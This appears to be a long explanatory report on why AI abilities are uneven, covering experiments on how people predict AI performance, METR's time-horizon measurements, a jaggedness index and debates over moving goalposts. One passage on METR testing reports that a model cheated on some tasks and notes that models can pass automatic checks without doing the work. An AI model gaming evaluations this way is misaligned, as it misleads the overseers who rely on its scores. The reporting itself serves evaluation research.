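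For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. They saw no connection, for example, between a question about a television comedy and one about arithmetic. This seems to conflict with Kelly's result, but Vafa's participants saw only a single answer, which is much less evidence than a series of scores, and they judged an unnamed language model without comparing it with a person. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people treat ability in mathematics as closely related to ability in physics, and less so to ability in literature.

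Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds, and used it to choose later questions that would make informative pairs. It predicted this fairly well, so people generalise in consistent ways. On average, it gave a 46% probability of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to lower them. The ability model implies the same pattern.

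Such habits can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user may correctly give the first model only arithmetic questions, and it will get them all right. The same user may assume that the second model can do all of mathematics. If the questions they give it are split equally among the three subjects, it will get a third of them wrong.

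The team looked for this effect in eight real models, using their trained predictor in place of human participants. For a user willing to rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, expectations matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For a user who required 99% confidence, they matched GPT-4 worst, at 0.379, compared with 0.392 for the small model Alpaca. That gap is tiny and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. Individual failures are more persuasive evidence. For example, participants who saw Llama-2 correctly answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that it could say which of two characters had done something clearly wrong, but it failed to do so.

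### Predicting what a machine will choose

People also expect machines to share their preferences. In January 2025, 300 Americans made a series of economic choices and then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, compared the predictions with the real choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of the problems give a sense of the results:

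| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems participants had faced themselves, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also projected their own tastes onto the chatbot. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average in the first problem predicted that the chatbot would give away about 3.5 more. Generous people also predicted a more generous chatbot in a problem they had not faced before, so participants were not simply repeating their earlier answers.

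He and colleagues ran the experiment again in September 2025, asking 300 new participants to predict other people's choices. These participants projected their own choices about as strongly as the earlier ones had, but their predictions were considerably more accurate. Projection seems to be a general habit that causes more error when people are predicting a machine.

A simple model shows how this could make an improved AI worse for its users. Suppose people who decide without research are typically off by 1 unit, research is too expensive, and a chatbot is always off by 2.1. A user who perceives only half of the chatbot's bias expects it to be off by 1.05, and so decides alone. If developers then reduce the bias to 1.9, the user expects it to be off by 0.95 and delegates the decision, which raises the user's error from 1 to 1.9. He and colleagues proved that this can happen in theory, but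 participants in their experiment could not delegate decisions.

### Later tests and experienced users

The most direct later test of human projection mostly failed to find it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. They had planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

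More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. The team had predicted that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more than errors on hard ones, but the average bids were 23 cents after easy-diagram errors and 25 cents after hard-diagram errors, a difference that could easily be chance. Errors on easy diagrams did slightly reduce how useful people said they expected AI to be, so such errors may affect opinions more than behaviour.

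Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine with an unhumanlike pattern of errors as long as they can see the pattern. People trust a calculator, for example, even though it can't hold a conversation. Participants in their study saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to spot. The diagrams also covered a narrow range of difficulty, from three boxes to seven, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux compared questions that about 9% of adults failed with others that 77% failed.

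*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that people expected AI help to save them 68.5 seconds per task, and that they misjudged the real saving on all four types of task, whether easy or hard. This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring beliefs about uplift, the improvement in a person's performance from AI help. The error was much the same on easy and hard tasks, so it looks more like a mistaken view of AI in general than like human projection.

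It is still unclear whether experience with AI helps people predict what it will do. Participants in the study by He and colleagues used AI tools two days a week on average. Those with more experience did not project their own choices onto GPT-4o noticeably less, or predict its choices more accurately. In the diagram experiment, however, errors on easy tasks seemed to put off people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. That would fit the theory that people project less as they learn more, but the team found this pattern only by searching through subgroups afterwards.

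Expertise in a task may not be enough to predict whether a machine can do it. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment in which highly trained management consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. None of these experiments tested AI researchers as a group. The researchers who expected machines to fold laundry decades before matching the best Putnam entrants may have been projecting human difficulty onto machines, but a survey of dates can't distinguish this from other reasons for the forecast.

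Telling people about a model's weaknesses has not worked reliably either. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to teach users which kinds of question a language model tends to get wrong. The teaching did not make users more accurate when they worked with the model. The models did have such patterns of failure, so the attempt did not fail for lack of something to teach.

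### From quiz questions to danger

None of these experiments asked participants to judge how dangerous a machine was. They mostly predicted answers to questions they had just tried themselves, so they had some sense of how hard each one was. Very few people have tried to grow a pathogen or break into a power station, so most would have to guess how hard such a task is for a person before projecting that difficulty onto a machine, and the guess could be wrong in either direction.

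If people judge danger in the same way, they will think a model that passes a difficult biology exam can help with every easier step of making a weapon, including steps it has no information about. They will also think a model that miscounts the letters in a word is too stupid to be a threat. Experts may reason differently, and their forecasts about biology are closer to the judgements that matter. A later section compares those forecasts with results.

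Which mistake does more harm also depends on how the prediction is used. Vafa and colleagues considered users who rely on a model only if it seems at least 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% likely to be right. These users lose most by trusting a model that fails. Someone guarding against a biological attack may need to act on a 5% chance that a model can help carry one out, and loses most by dismissing a model that succeeds. That person may be reasonably cautious in overreacting when a model succeeds at a hard task, but overreacting when it fails at an easy one could be disastrous.

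## What makes a task hard for a machine

People judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for a human, partly because they don't know what makes a task hard for machines. Engineers know some of the reasons. Six properties of a task explain much of where machines have succeeded and failed so far, although the properties overlap and nobody has worked out how much each one matters.

### Properties that matter

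Machines do best when someone can write down all the rules of a task, including what counts as finishing it. Chess and some software tasks are like this. A C compiler, which turns code in the programming language C into instructions for a processor, has to follow a published standard, so what it should do is mostly clear. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about 50% of the time on software tasks that take an engineer 12 hours. Yet AI agents had by then written a C compiler and a web browser, which Cotra thinks would take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws, but they were better than the 12-hour figure would suggest. Tidying a living room has no published standard, because the right place for a toy depends on who lives there.

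A task is also easier for a machine if a program can check the answer quickly. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, so every attempt must be graded. A program can often check a calculation or a piece of code within seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, links the rapid gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training.

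A checker also helps once the model is in use. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. About five of the 500 proofs will be right, and the user needs a checker to find them quickly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task with no automatic check. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Breaking into a computer, by contrast, is easy to check, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Easy checking therefore helps machines with some dangerous tasks as well as harmless ones.

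The amount of relevant training data can matter more than how complicated a task is. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model learned from a million solutions, each starting from a random arrangement. It failed on only two of 3,000 new random boards. But it also failed on a board one move from the solution and on a board already solved, where it should have done nothing. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

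The model fails on easy boards because it learned from random ones, which are almost never easy. The puzzle has about 10.5 trillion solvable arrangements, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random examples will usually include none of them. Someone who saw the model try only easy boards would think it useless, but after seeing it try only hard ones, they would never think to test it on easy ones. Commercial models learn from far more varied material, so their gaps are rarer but harder to guess.

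Search can replace insight when a machine can list the options and score the results. One example is combining four numbers to make 24, the type of puzzle on which Wang and colleagues found people and models furthest apart. People look for a promising step, such as getting to 3 × 8. A computer can try every combination. There are 24 orders for the numbers, 64 ways to choose three operations and five ways to place the brackets, which makes at most 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 combinations. Search helps much less with writing a novel, because nobody can list the possible plots or score an unfinished one.

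Long tasks leave more room for mistakes. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from an error, it completes n steps with probability p^n. It has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at 99% per step and 138 steps at 99.5%, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps it can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses debugging a complex system as an example of a typical long task, since each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a long task, because a thousand copies of a model could do one each. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so length matters less when there is a good way to check the work.

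Physical action combines most of these difficulties. Moravec used evolution to explain why people find movement easy, but the obstacles a robotics company faces are more practical. A robot practising on real beds can't practise faster than real time, its mistakes can break things, and the internet has plenty of text but few records of how firmly a hand grips a sheet. Google and Waymo spent 11 years on driverless cars before opening a service to the public. Growing a pathogen takes laboratory work, so a model that knew every textbook might still need a person to do it.

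### Mathematics with a proof checker

Here are rough ratings for three tasks that people would probably rank in a very different order of difficulty:

| | Proving a theorem in Lean | Designing a useful AI evaluation | Making a bed in an unfamiliar home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Complete | Vague | Mostly unwritten |
| Automatic check | Yes | No | Difficult |
| Training data | Plentiful, and models can generate more | Few good examples | Scarce |
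| Search | Useful, since the checker rejects bad steps | Little use, since nothing scores the options | Limited outside simulations |
| Length | Sometimes enormous | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| Physical action | None | None | Throughout |

Length is the only one of these features that makes mathematics hard for a machine, and a proof checker offsets much of that difficulty. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long, and a person working at that length without a check would almost certainly make a mistake. The proof checker Lean rejects an invalid step wherever it occurs. A mathematician or a model can also divide a long proof into smaller results and check each separately, so an error in one does not spread unnoticed to the rest.

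This explanation is much easier to give in hindsight. Programs that check proofs have existed since the late 1960s, but for half a century they did not make machines good at research mathematics, because no program could propose promising steps. The properties in the table help identify where machines will improve quickly once a suitable method exists, but they are less useful for predicting when someone will find that method. Deciding which theorems are worth proving also still takes judgement, which a checker can't provide.

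### Errors on easy questions

If these properties matter, the tasks that are hard for machines should only partly match those that are hard for people. Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested this in a 2024 Nature paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They gave several generations of language models questions ranging from simple sums and scrambled words to science, and compared the models' errors with how hard people considered each question.

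The two kinds of difficulty partly agreed, since models made more errors on questions that people considered harder. But Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty so low that a user could trust the models completely, so users could not avoid errors by sticking to simple requests. Newer models had improved mainly on hard questions, and they had become more likely to give a wrong answer where an older model would have avoided answering. The models studied are now obsolete, and their error rates are no guide to those of current models.

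A single scale may be the wrong way to measure how hard a task is for a machine. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead use 18 scales, each measuring a demand such as logical reasoning, scientific knowledge or understanding other minds. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and its top category covers level 5 and above. In a well-known test for children, Sally puts her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. That question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

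The team had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks by following written guidelines. They call the result ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. An AI system that takes the test receives an ability level on each of the same scales. Suppose its levels on four of them are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the question demands a 4 on the second scale and the system has only a 2. An average score can't predict or explain failure on a particular question in this way. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest, but that score doesn't show which problems it would get wrong.

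Two of the scales measure features that make questions harder without requiring deeper thought. Atypicality measures how unusual a question is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. Volume measures how much work a question involves. If a model gets each simple addition right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though no single sum is harder.

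Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. It predicted better than rival programs that used the text of the questions, most clearly on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. This matters for safety because nobody has a record of a model's results on a danger that hasn't arisen yet. But the test used 15 language models and single written questions, so it is weaker evidence about an agent that works for days.

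The ability levels rose unevenly. Larger models mostly gained knowledge. Models that reason at length before answering gained most in logic and mathematics and, to the team's apparent surprise, in understanding other people.

### Human working time as a scale

METR measures tasks on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed this scale because models reach top scores on individual benchmarks so quickly that researchers had no good way to compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025.

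To get the human times, METR mostly hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives a model six tries at each task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. Apart from β, this is the formula test designers use for pupils, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. METR has in effect set λ, the weight on human difficulty, to 1. Unlike the participants in the experiments on human projection, METR can check that assumption against thousands of results.

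A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. People also misread the horizon as meaning that the model can do half of everything a person does in two hours, but METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work, and the professionals who do them start without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would.

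Time horizons have grown very fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts their doubling time at seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that November, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low.

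METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in that set were 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR has since added longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. No variation changed the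 doubling time by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. An automatic check makes a task easier to train on, but a model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task.

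### Where human time predicts success

Software tasks that take people longer are generally harder for machines, but the difficulty doesn't rise evenly. METR assumes that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Machine difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, and rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

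Human time is also a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only the human time would have put its chance of success near 50% on every task, which would have been badly wrong for most of them. The tasks evidently differed in some way that affected the model's success but had little effect on how long people took.

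The biggest discrepancies appear when the work is messier than METR's original tasks. METR found that agents did worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran checks. It saw similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

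In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, examined where agents still do badly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that these agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. For these tasks, the kind of work seems to matter at least as much as how long it takes.

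In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses such data to attack METR's whole approach. He thinks the relevant figure is the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. On real work, he puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI's models and 41 times as long for Google's.

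That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The METR-based figures are extrapolated from another index of AI ability, and the 80% standard is very sensitive to bad tasks. If more than a fifth of the jobs that employees give an agent are impossible or too vague to complete, no agent can reach 80%. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his analysis. But other evidence supports the basic finding. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

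The time people take on a task is therefore the best guide to its difficulty for a machine when the tasks being compared are similar, such as self-contained programming jobs that can be checked automatically, or Wang and colleagues' puzzles of a single type.

### An index of jaggedness

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to put a number on this unevenness, which they and others call jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by comparing a model's score on each test with the scores of people:

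z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread, so a z of 1 means the model is one typical spread above the human average. To stop one extraordinary result from dominating, Morris and colleagues cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped scores across N tests:

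J = √((1/N) × Σ(z − mean z)²)

The index measures only how much the gap between a model's performance and people's varies across tests. Even a useless model has an index of 0 if it trails people by the same margin on every test, as does a model that beats them by the same margin on every test.

The paper illustrates the index with two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives a z-score of (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On the first version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, which gives a z-score of −1.02. Each z-score is about 1.5 from the mean of the two, so the index is 1.50.

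| | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both, and its performance is more even because it gained far more in visual reasoning than in mathematics. But Morris and colleagues acknowledge that two tests only illustrate the method. Using bed-making instead of ARC would have produced a much larger index for both models.

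Part of the fall also comes from the tests' maximum scores, 15 on AIME and 100% on ARC, which limit z to 2.50 and 1.57. As a model approaches perfect scores on both, its index approaches 0.47, whatever its other abilities. By November 2026 the leading models scored 98.5% on that version of ARC, so this pair of tests could no longer show much about how uneven the models' abilities were.

The indexes also depend on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues compare the models with experts in mathematics but with people in general on ARC. Most adults would solve few AIME problems, so if people in general were the baseline in mathematics too, both models would probably hit the cap of 3 there, and their indexes would rise to about 2.0 and 1.3. Either baseline is human, so a model counts as smooth when its strengths and weaknesses match the human pattern. People would look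 jagged themselves if a calculator were the standard.

### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

Models have improved at nearly everything researchers measure, including their weak areas. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. It now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though METR's staff would not use any of the model's designs. The leading models have also gone from failing most ARC puzzles to solving nearly all of them. But because models are improving in their strong areas too, their pattern of abilities is not necessarily converging on the human one.

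AI's strengths are also changing, often faster than its weaknesses. In mathematics, AI has gone from solving contest problems to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, while household robots still fail at almost half of their chores in unfamiliar homes. Morris and colleagues, who also suggest uses for their index in safety policy, expect jaggedness to last. They allow that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to overcome its remaining weaknesses, but no current system has done so. For now, AI's abilities are improving without becoming more even. In office work, the widest gap is between tasks that a program can check and tasks that a person has to judge.

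That gap can mislead people in both directions. Someone who hears that a model has a week-long horizon may expect it to run a research project alone, but that takes judgement that models still lack. Someone who hears that agents are reliable for only 16 minutes of real work may feel safe, but an attacker using a model to break into a computer needs only one attempt to work and can see immediately when it has.

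## Redefining intelligence after a machine succeeds

When a machine does something that people thought needed intelligence, they can raise their opinion of the machine or lower their opinion of the task. The second response is called the AI effect. Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, described it in 2002. Whenever researchers figure out a piece of AI, he said, "it stops being magical; we say, 'Oh, that's just a computation'". The historian Pamela McCorduck also noticed how often people respond this way. In *Machines Who Think* (2004), she called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes, which leaves AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved.

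Alan Turing had expected something similar in 1948. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes his remark that "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict. He also knew that people can easily imagine intelligence that isn't there. Researchers later called this the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements back into questions. People can fear a simple program because of the ELIZA effect, or dismiss a powerful one because of the AI effect.

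*Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) reports a survey of 1,527 American adults from November 2023. Only 31% considered navigation apps to be AI and 38% translation tools, compared with 61% for chatbots. The pollsters attribute this to the AI effect. But that effect is a change in what people count as AI, which a single poll can't detect, and many respondents may never have thought of a navigation app as AI.

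### Experiments on what makes people human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin came closer to measuring such a change. After AlphaGo's victories, they noticed that people discussing the news often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the experiments that followed. Santoro and Monin listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and recognising faces, and ten they considered distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents put humans ahead on all 20, but only narrowly on the shared ones.

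In the main experiment, about half of some 800 participants read an article about the AI revolution and the rest read one about trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

Santoro and Monin ran four such experiments with nearly 5,000 people in total, according to their article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In one, just mentioning that AI was improving raised the ratings. They designed another to check whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

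Santoro and Monin named their finding the AI effect, but it differs from what McCorduck described. They expected people who read about AI to rate the attributes humans share with machines, such as logic, as less essential to being human, but they did not. Participants were also judging what makes someone human, not what makes something intelligent. A person can decide that love matters more to being human without changing their mind about whether chess requires intelligence. The participants also took part before ChatGPT made language models familiar.

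*Moving the Goal Posts* extends the finding to art. After ChatGPT's release, people discussing art on Reddit and critics writing for the website Artnet put more weight on criteria that don't apply to AI. In an experiment, people who had first evaluated an AI-made sculpture also gave these criteria more weight when they later rated a human-made one.

People don't always respond to AI by stressing how they differ from it. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that when automated agents seemed to have social and emotional abilities, people saw human employees as less human and treated them worse. This effect was weaker when the agents had abilities that no human could have.

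### Alexander's three explanations

In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) reviewed milestones that machines had passed without convincing anyone they were intelligent. He predicted that language models would pass the Turing test within a year or two, if they hadn't already, and that nobody would care. GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025. The science writer Deni Ellis Béchard, quoted in Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025), said this "barely made the news".

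Alexander suggested three explanations. Intelligence may be unexpectedly easy to mimic, people may be too proud to grant it to a machine, or "intelligence" may be a meaningless concept because it always consists of parts that don't seem intelligent. He accepted all three but suspected the last was the most important.

Mimicry describes ELIZA well, because it could keep a conversation going with no knowledge of the subject. It doesn't describe Deep Blue, whose moves beat Kasparov, and it fits the general-purpose models of 2026 even less. In 2024, Alexander could write that AI's new proofs covered only specific questions in one field and that hardly anyone was interested in them, but nobody could say that about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

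Pride probably explains some of the defensive talk that Santoro and Monin noticed. But people don't seem to be generally too proud to credit machines. Participants in Santoro and Monin's experiments did not downgrade logic, and the online workers in Kelly's trivia experiment rated an AI partner above an equally accurate person. Kasparov even suspected something like human creativity behind a move that Deep Blue had picked at random.

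The third explanation fits what Turing and Brooks said. Once people learn how a program works, they see only search or statistics. By this account, large language models should still seem intelligent, because nobody can fully explain how they produce their answers. Yet many people call them mere pattern matching. Monin told Simmons that such critics forget how much people learn by imitation too. Explaining a program as search or statistics also doesn't show that intelligence is meaningless. A person can play chess even though no single brain cell can, and one can measure how many different tasks a person or a machine can learn without deciding whether its parts are intelligent.

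### When it is right to change one's mind

People had a good reason to think less of chess as a test of intelligence after 1997. Deep Blue's win raised the estimated chance that a narrow system could play chess that well, which made playing well weaker evidence of intelligence. This reasoning doesn't depend on human pride, so someone who admired Deep Blue should have drawn the same conclusion.

It is more suspicious when someone treats a machine's failures as important and then says that its success means nothing. Probability theory limits how far anyone can do this. If S is success, F is failure and G means that the system has general intelligence, then before the test

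P(G) = P(G | S) × P(S) + P(G | F) × P(F)

In this report's first example, the system had a 5.45% chance of success. Success would raise the estimated probability that the system is general from 5% to about 83%, and failure would lower it to about 0.5%. Weighted by the probability of each result, these two figures average to the original 5%. If success would leave the estimate at 5%, failure must leave it there too. A critic who would have lowered their estimate after a failure must therefore raise it after a success, unless they have since learned something else, such as how the system did the task.

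One test of a critic's good faith is whether they explained why a machine's success wouldn't show intelligence before the machine succeeded. Hofstadter passes this test for the Winograd Schema Challenge because he warned about engineers' tricks in 2011. He fails it for chess because he changed his mind only as machines came close to beating the champion. Yet he was right to change his mind, and he openly said that he had. The test is useful for spotting bad excuses, but it also fails critics who have honestly learned something.

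An objection raised after a machine succeeds can still deserve respect if it makes a new prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* takes this idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding circles to their model to fit the planets' known movements, but the additions predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory implied, astronomers also made an addition to save their theory, but theirs could be tested. They proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there.

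The objection that Deep Blue won by searching can be tested, unlike the objection that it "isn't real intelligence." The first implies that the machine will be useless at anything its search wasn't built for, which anyone could check by asking it a question about chess in English.

The essay uses this standard to defend François Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each new version tests a specific ability that models lacked when the version came out, such as exploring an unfamiliar game, and a model can prove the designers wrong by passing. The defence is persuasive for any one version, but if every success leads to another test, critics could postpone a verdict indefinitely even though each test is fair. They could avoid this by stating in advance how much a success would change their minds and what it would not prove.

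### Two ways to underrate a machine

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two habits that lead researchers to underrate language models. Both depend on the difference between competence, what a system could do under ideal conditions, and performance, how well it does on a particular test. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are quick to suspect that a successful model lacks competence, like a student who cheats, but seldom consider that a failing model may be competent, like a student who does badly because of nerves.

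They call the first habit auxiliary oversight: assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence. One of their examples is a test of grammar in nested sentences. In "The keys that the man by the cabinets holds are rusty", the reader has to match "are" with "keys" despite the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people did better than language models on difficult sentences like this. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had faced.

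This kind of defence is easy to abuse, since one can always find an excuse for a failure. Webb and colleagues found that language models were good at letter puzzles, in which the solver sees how one string of letters changes and makes the same change to another. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models did poorly unless they could run code. Whether counting is a separate skill or part of the puzzle is debatable. Lampinen's defence is stronger because he removed the obstacle he had named and the models then succeeded.

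The second habit, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a success because the machine's method differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general method of adding numbers that differs from the one people use. Unlike a model that only looks up memorised answers, it can add, because its method works on sums it has never seen. By this standard Deep Blue was competent at chess, since its search could handle positions that nobody had prepared it for. Denying this would be chauvinism, but doubting that Deep Blue was good at anything else would not.

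### The proof nobody has read

Deep Blue lost its mystique when people learned how it worked. Critics of the November 2026 Riemann proof, by contrast, complain that nobody understands it.

There is no serious doubt that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept an invalid proof. But according to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), no human has read all 17 million lines. It quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

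The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has traditionally done more than establish that something is true. Mathematicians could grasp its main ideas, share them and use them elsewhere, and could, at least in principle, check it themselves without having to trust anyone. Many mathematicians regard a fully formal proof, with every step spelled out for a machine, as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal, because a proof can meet it and still teach them nothing.

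Intelligible arguments have their own weaknesses, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which he had written for human readers without using AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements. The whole argument also depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

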